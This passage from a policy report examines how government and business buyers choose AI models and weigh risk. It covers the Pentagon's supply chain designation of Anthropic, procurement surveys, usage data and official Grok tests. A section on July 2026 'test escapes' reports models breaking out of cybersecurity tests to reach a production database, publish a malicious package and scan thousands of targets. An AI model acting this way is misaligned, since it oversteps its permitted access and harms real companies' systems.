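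On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said the court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower statute, but that the ruling didn't control the case under the broader one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20, 2026) expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law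 stands in the meantime.

### The arguments over Anthropic's restrictions

The Pentagon treats a vendor's restrictions as a danger to its operations because the vendor can change a model that officers rely on. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, summarized in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told Palantir of its concerns about its technology's role in the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

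Anthropic treats the same restrictions as a safeguard. It argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A buyer could examine the first argument with tests, because it concerns what the product can do. The second would apply even to a model that never made mistakes, so tests could not settle it.

There is a good case for leaving the second kind of decision to a government. Voters can remove elected officials and courts can review their decisions, whereas a company's executives answer mostly to its owners. A department that buys from five developers would also find it hard to follow five lists of forbidden uses that the developers might revise. But "lawful" is a low standard for a new technology. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before machines could read millions of messages, and a government's own lawyers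 usually decide first what the law permits.

### Declining a product

A buyer can normally decline a product because it dislikes the terms. If the benefits office wants a model that can discuss immigration status and a vendor forbids that use, the office can choose another vendor without proving the restriction unreasonable. The Pentagon could likewise have let its contract with Anthropic end, and suppliers have no general right to sell to it.

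Public buyers, unlike private companies, are bound by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that it protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Anthropic's contract terms and public views express the same beliefs about safety, so it is hard to tell which provoked the officials.

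### Excluding a vendor from other companies' contracts

A supply chain designation goes further than declining to buy, because it also bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems. Some power of this kind is clearly useful, since software that could fail at a critical moment poses much the same risk whether the Pentagon buys it directly or gets it inside a contractor's product.

The judges disagreed about which vendors the 2018 law covers. The law refers to the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that the law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson noted that the surrounding words include "sabotage", which suggests deliberate and deceptive acts. On that reading, the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government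 dislikes. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The dissent seems stronger on this point. A buyer knows about a restriction written into a contract and can plan around it, while supply chain law mostly exists for dangers the buyer can't see. If an open refusal counts as a supply chain risk, developers have a reason to keep quiet about their models' limits, which would make it harder for every buyer to choose a model. However, the majority's reading fits the broad words "any person", and a model that stops mid-operation does the same damage whatever its developer intended.

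The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" rather than look for a narrower measure by studying every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. That saved the Pentagon time, but a contractor using Claude to check spelling in a maintenance manual faced the same rule as one using it to choose targets. Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic would have gone further, covering work unrelated to the military. The California court blocked that order, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Pentagon systems would not justify it.

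### Whether anyone showed interference

The published accounts of the case don't describe Anthropic ever disabling Claude during an operation. Michael's memorandum cited "material doubts" about whether the company might do so, and Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Both statements are predictions. The court found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that there was a risk, but it did not find that interference had taken place.

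Anthropic said that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models that "remain trapped in amber". The court's point is reasonable for later versions, since any buyer who upgrades depends on the developer's choices, but it is weaker for a version already in use. If Anthropic can't alter a copy running on the Pentagon's own systems, the danger comes with the next upgrade, which the Pentagon can test before installing.

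Trained refusals are easier to measure than a company's intentions. A tester could give Claude a thousand lawful military tasks, excluding the two prohibited uses, and count the refusals. The reported reasons for the exclusion don't include a refusal rate. A low rate would have made the fear of sudden shutdowns harder to justify, while a high rate would have given the Pentagon a better argument than a disputed conversation with a contractor.

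Some of the terms in GSA's clause address the same fear with fewer drawbacks. Advance notice of new versions, an overlap between old and new versions, and the right to run secret tests would all help a buyer discover unwanted refusals before they cause problems. These terms would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon also wanted to use Claude in ways that Anthropic openly forbade. For most buyers, though, the usual risk is an unexpected refusal, which these terms help reduce.

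The case also shows that a model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance. The benefits office isn't bound by a Pentagon designation, but its software maker may also sell to military contractors and drop Claude for all its customers because supporting two models costs too much. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which is close to the six months DoorDash said it might need to replace a model embedded in a larger system. An office that uses a chatbot daily should ask its vendor which other model could run it, and test that model while the current one is still available.

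## What decides actual purchases

Officials at the benefits office might say that safety comes first, score proposals mostly on the project plan, and then accept a chatbot that their existing software vendor adds for free. Buyers' stated priorities, their requests to vendors, and their final choices can differ, so it helps to separate them. Surveys record the priorities, interviews and purchasing documents show the requests, and payment and usage records show the choices.

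### What buyers say

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports results from an annual survey of executives about AI by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The survey covered 100 companies, each with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 81% were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier, and 65% preferred to buy from an established supplier when one had a suitable product, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

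The firm discloses that it has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI leads the survey, with 78% of the companies using its models in production. An outside company picked the executives from its own database, without random sampling, so advanced users of AI may be over-represented. Even with a random sample of 100, the 65% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

Risk appears in the published results only as trust and data security. About 80% of the companies were comfortable having the developer host the model, up from about 40% in March 2024. An executive who trusts a developer may expect it to keep data private, stay in business or supply a model that answers correctly, and only the last relates to the benefits office's error cap. The results don't show whether anyone had compared models' failure rates.

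Supply Chain Dive reports that G2, a software review site, surveyed 1,169 business decision-makers. Most said their companies had stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology, though these could range from an extra security form to a cap on errors. Nearly half of the enterprise buyers had switched software suppliers to get better AI features. G2 has a stake too, because software vendors pay it for marketing.

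Government statistics offices have no such stake, but they ask firms why they don't use AI, rather than how they choose a model. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI and decided against it whether data protection, unclear legal liability or ethical concerns were among the reasons. The US Census Bureau asked American firms in the winter of 2023–24 why they weren't using AI, and the most common answer was that AI didn't apply to their business. Both surveys treat risk as a reason to avoid AI altogether, so neither can show whether a firm chose one model over another because it was safer.

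McKinsey's 2026 survey is larger than a16z's, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). But that figure doesn't show why organizations chose their models, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

Executives and the trade press mostly describe risk as a matter of security and data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a vendor's data retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores. *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026) quotes Lori Beer, JPMorgan Chase's global chief information officer, on "appropriately balancing risk and innovation". Taken literally, "balancing" describes weighted scoring rather than a risk limit, but the remark is weak evidence of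 the bank's actual rules.

### What requests and scoring sheets ask for

Johnson and colleagues' interviews with 19 employees from seven US cities give a closer view of how buyers choose. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers checked them against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies, and solicitation and contract templates, where available. They found the cities through their own contacts and those contacts' introductions, so large cities are over-represented. The study covers all kinds of AI, including gunshot detectors, and predates OMB's 2025 memoranda.

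The known criteria on one city's scoring sheet are the project plan and the vendor's qualifications, neither of which measures how often a product is wrong. Cost had a clearer influence. Four of the 19 employees recalled decisions not to buy an AI system because it was too expensive.

Cities considered risk mainly when they already had an office or a law that dealt with it. Cities with privacy programs asked vendors how they had collected their training data and whether people had consented. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more positively about AI for policing. Two cities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product even if neither had tested it.

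Three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing process for AI. The most common change, made or planned, was to add questions or contract terms, often taken from the GovAI Coalition. More than half of vendors had returned the coalition's FactSheet without any performance results. Three cities had also set up an AI review separate from the formal scoring. Such a review can lead to a rejection or a demand for safeguards, but it doesn't add points to a safer product's score.

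Even a city that wanted to score vendors on measured risk would have struggled, because vendors' private test results weren't comparable. Three employees said vendors had refused to break accuracy down by categories such as race or sex.

The cities acquired most of their AI without a formal solicitation. One city, for example, ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Such purchases leave no scoring sheets, so a study of scoring sheets would miss them.

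Records of formal competitions are hard to study too. A US federal agency has to document why it chose the winner, but it rarely publishes the full document. Public contract databases mainly list the winner, the price and the dates. A losing bidder can ask for an explanation, and parts of an evaluation become public if the bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and GAO publishes a decision. Researchers could look for risk comparisons by reading many of those decisions, but the studies discussed here used interviews, surveys and payment data.

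For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 public records requests in 23 states about programs that predict outcomes like crime or child abuse. Most of the governments could provide little information about how the algorithms worked. Federal agencies may not be learning much from their own files either. GAO found that the agencies it reviewed weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, although OMB wants them to share such knowledge through a GSA website.

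### What usage and price data show

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would get 3 to 5% more use.

This doesn't show that buyers ignore price. The study compares different models, and the more capable ones tend to cost more and attract more users. This would flatten the relationship between price and usage even if every buyer chose the cheapest model that could do the job.

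Payment data suggest that price matters. Ramp, an expense management company, tracks its business customers' AI spending. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, writes that some businesses had set company-wide defaults to steer staff toward cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of tokens had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that those models still received 69.5% of spending in October.

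*State of AI* interprets the heavy use of expensive Claude models as a "preference for quality and reliability". But the price and usage figures can't show whether developers pay extra because a model writes better code, because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes, or because switching is a nuisance.

OpenRouter is a good place to look for fast reactions to a new risk result. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly, that their usage levels off within weeks, and that many applications use several models at once. Developers who already use several models can move work away from one of them without a new contract.

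The benefits office is a very different customer from OpenRouter's buyers, whom *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes as mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from that group, and they probably switch more slowly once they have validated a model in their own systems.

Testing can slow a switch to another model. If the benefits office spends hundreds of hours testing model B, it has to repeat much of that work before it can safely replace B. In usage data, a buyer that stays with a model it tested carefully can look the same as one that never compared models.

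### Nearly free models for federal agencies

GSA's OneGov program, launched in April 2025, made prices almost irrelevant for federal agencies. ChatGPT and Claude each cost $1 per agency per year. In September 2025, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per agency until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). GSA (2025) announced that the deal included introductory training and a path to upgraded subscriptions that meet stricter federal security standards.

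With offers this close to zero, federal agencies have little reason to choose on current price, so they are a useful place to look for other reasons. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the agencies' 2025 inventories of AI uses, which name a vendor for more than 400 uses.

| Technology | Uses in the 2025 inventories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
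| Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 26 |
| xAI's Grok | 3 |

These numbers don't establish that agencies avoided Grok because it was riskier. Many agencies already used Microsoft's office software, so OpenAI's lead partly reflects the preference for established suppliers that executives reported to a16z. Grok also didn't become available until late September, which left little time for it to appear in a 2025 inventory.

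The inventories also have gaps. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Reuters that agencies differed in what they counted as a use. Brookings notes that agencies report only what they can share publicly. An entry can also represent either a small pilot or a tool that thousands of employees use.

Quality is another possible reason for the low count. A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok was "just not the best model out there". xAI had also only recently begun seeking FedRAMP High authorization, a federal security approval that cloud services need for sensitive work. But several agencies had tested or reviewed Grok for safety, so its case shows more directly how officials used risk findings.

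### Official tests of Grok and what agencies bought

| Finding | What officials did |
|---|---|
| November 2024: the National Security Agency (NSA) finds security concerns with Grok that other models don't share | Parts of the Pentagon avoid Grok, but in July 2025 the Pentagon gives xAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| Summer 2025: GSA tests Grok 3 and Grok 4 and decides that Grok 4 can be used within its guidelines | GSA offers Grok to all agencies for $0.42 |
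| By February 2026: a GSA team reports "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | GSA keeps Grok off its USAi testing platform, and the OneGov offer continues |
| April 2026: Grok reportedly fails to meet the Department of Veterans Affairs' requirements | xAI loses the bid |

Most of the details about the NSA and Pentagon come from unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The NSA's review was classified and covered several models, including Claude. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red-teaming by xAI.

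The same office gave xAI its contract in 2025, after a change of administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got contracts of the same size. The earlier findings may have been out of date, because xAI had released new models since the NSA's review. They may also have mattered less to officials who wanted to experiment with several suppliers. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had tested Grok the way it normally tests what it buys, and what it had done about the NSA's and GSA's concerns.

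GSA's 2025 decision on Grok is the clearest case of an official risk test before a deal. According to FedScoop, Wired reported that an earlier deal had fallen through, and two of Wired's sources believed Grok's antisemitic posts on X were the cause. GSA's AI safety team then tried to reproduce the problems, looked for their cause and tested both Grok models for systematic bias. After receiving the results, the chief data officer's office decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines, an official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*).

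In this pass/fail test, GSA had to decide whether Grok 4 met its guidelines, not whether it was safer than Claude or Gemini. The public can't check how demanding the guidelines were because, as Lawfare points out, people outside government can't see the results of such tests.

A later GSA report was much less favorable to Grok, finding it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting. Testing a model in an "unguarded" setup may exaggerate the risk of the finished product, as it would have for Mistral Small in the Nigerian test.

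Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had rigorously evaluated Grok and followed its procedures. Agencies could order Grok for $0.42 but couldn't try it on USAi, the platform GSA had built for comparing models. An agency that wanted to compare Grok with its rivals first had to get access to it some other way.

The Department of Veterans Affairs may have rejected Grok over risk, but the published account gives too little detail to tell. One unnamed person told Reuters that Grok hadn't met the department's requirements, without specifying which ones. They could have concerned wrong answers, security approval or the ability to connect to the department's records.

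### Buyers' reactions to the 2026 test escapes

In July 2026 leading models broke out of cybersecurity tests and entered real companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic found one Claude model had gained access to a production database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. Google and Meta later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

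If these disclosures had driven many customers away, Ramp's data should show it. Ramp counts a business as a developer's customer in any month when the business pays for that developer's products.

In the table, the July and September figures follow from the monthly changes that Ramp reported.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
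| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Neither developer visibly lost customers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April. Anthropic kept its lead after both disclosures.

A smaller reaction could still be hidden in these figures. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, published before the disclosures, reports that Anthropic gained 1.4 percentage points in a month. In August, Anthropic gained 0.34 points. If 2% of its customers had left because of the incidents, its share would have fallen by about 0.9 points, and ordinary growth could have more than offset that. The slowdown could equally have come from summer holidays or from having fewer new customers left to win.

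Spending is also hard to interpret. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median business's monthly AI spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Kharazian suggests that holidays, price cuts and a move to cheaper models explain the drop. By October the figure was about $10,200. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when the disclosures came out, but expects it to pick up again.

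Ramp's measure also misses changes within a company. A bank that stopped using Claude for agents but kept it for summarizing documents would still count as a customer. Kharazian says 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few large customers could cut back sharply with almost no effect on the number of businesses that pay.

Banks appear to have responded by changing how they use the models. *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some banks were putting stricter limits on their own AI agents. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, treats the incidents as a reason for banks to stay vigilant while they adopt the technology. This response is sensible because four leading developers have had similar incidents, so switching between them wouldn't clearly reduce the risk.

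A bank could also move to open-weight models that it runs itself. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident revived the debate over open and closed models. Ramp found no large shift to open models in August, when only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used the routing platforms it treats as a sign of open-model use. But that figure wouldn't include a bank that runs downloaded weights on its own servers.

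SpaceXAI, which sells Grok, gained customers quickly despite a poor safety reputation. The share of businesses paying for its products rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian attributes the rise to its coding product and a popular new agent. These buyers may have judged that the older findings about Grok no longer applied, or may never have looked at them.

### Four signs of influence

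Statistical risk comparisons could influence purchases in ways that outsiders seldom see. Four signs would make that influence visible.

| Sign | Closest known case | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| An award record cites a comparison | None | Nothing either way, because most evaluation records are private |
| A buyer rejects a bid because of a comparison | Parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok after the NSA's review | Some influence, according to unnamed sources |
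| A new result reverses a choice | GSA approved Grok 4 after testing it | A test probably mattered, but it wasn't a comparison |
| Buyers pay more for measured lower risk | None | Nothing either way, because the demand studies didn't measure risk |

The NSA's review is the closest example of this kind of influence, because it compared several models and some potential users acted on the result. But its method is unpublished, so the NSA may have compared failure rates or relied on experts' judgment. The city IT director who turned down a vendor for calling its performance information "proprietary" also acted on risk, but had no result to compare.

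Buyers sometimes reverse choices for less formal reasons. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues stopped paying for Zoom because staff were "uncomfortable with their AI notetaker". GSA's earlier Grok deal reportedly collapsed after offensive public posts. People can understand a public scandal without statistical training, unlike the performance figures that puzzled city staff in both the US and Amsterdam.

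A price premium is the easiest of the four signs to define. Economists could estimate an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b × quality + c × harmful error rate,

with data on many models. If c is negative, models with fewer harmful errors cost more at the same quality. Researchers would need error rates measured on the same questions for every model, which private vendor tests don't provide. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as large developers charging more for a familiar name.

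Prices alone could also miss the effect, because developers usually publish one price for everyone, and a safer model might gain more customers at the same price. The OneGov prices are nearly equal, which makes it possible to look for this. Grok's three uses are consistent with agencies avoiding risk, but equally consistent with agencies preferring better models or the software they already own. More than two-thirds of respondents to the G2 survey would pay extra for AI features that had shown their value, but this is only indirect evidence of whether they would pay extra for fewer harmful errors.

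If few people could have seen a comparison influence a purchase, finding no examples is weak evidence that comparisons have no influence. An agency might have rejected a chatbot last month after testing 6,000 answers, and neither it nor the losing vendor would have much reason to announce it. Showing that comparisons have no influence would require cases where a buyer had a credible comparison, understood it and ignored it.

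The Pentagon's 2025 contract with xAI is the nearest known case, since the government already had an unfavorable comparison. But that comparison was eight months old and covered earlier models, and it isn't clear how much weight it carried with the officials who awarded the contract. Ramp's figures record what buyers did, so they are better evidence of how businesses reacted to the escapes, and they suggest that alarming incidents didn't cause a mass departure. They can't show how the same buyers would have reacted to a fair test in which one model made 8 harmful errors in 10,000 answers and another made 30.

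Researchers could use OpenRouter's data to help test whether government evaluations influence which models people use. They could measure each model's share of use before and after a government tester publishes a result, and compare the change with that of similar untested models. A drop for the models that did badly would suggest influence. No change would be evidence against influence among application developers, who can switch most easily, but it would reveal little about a state office with a two-year contract.
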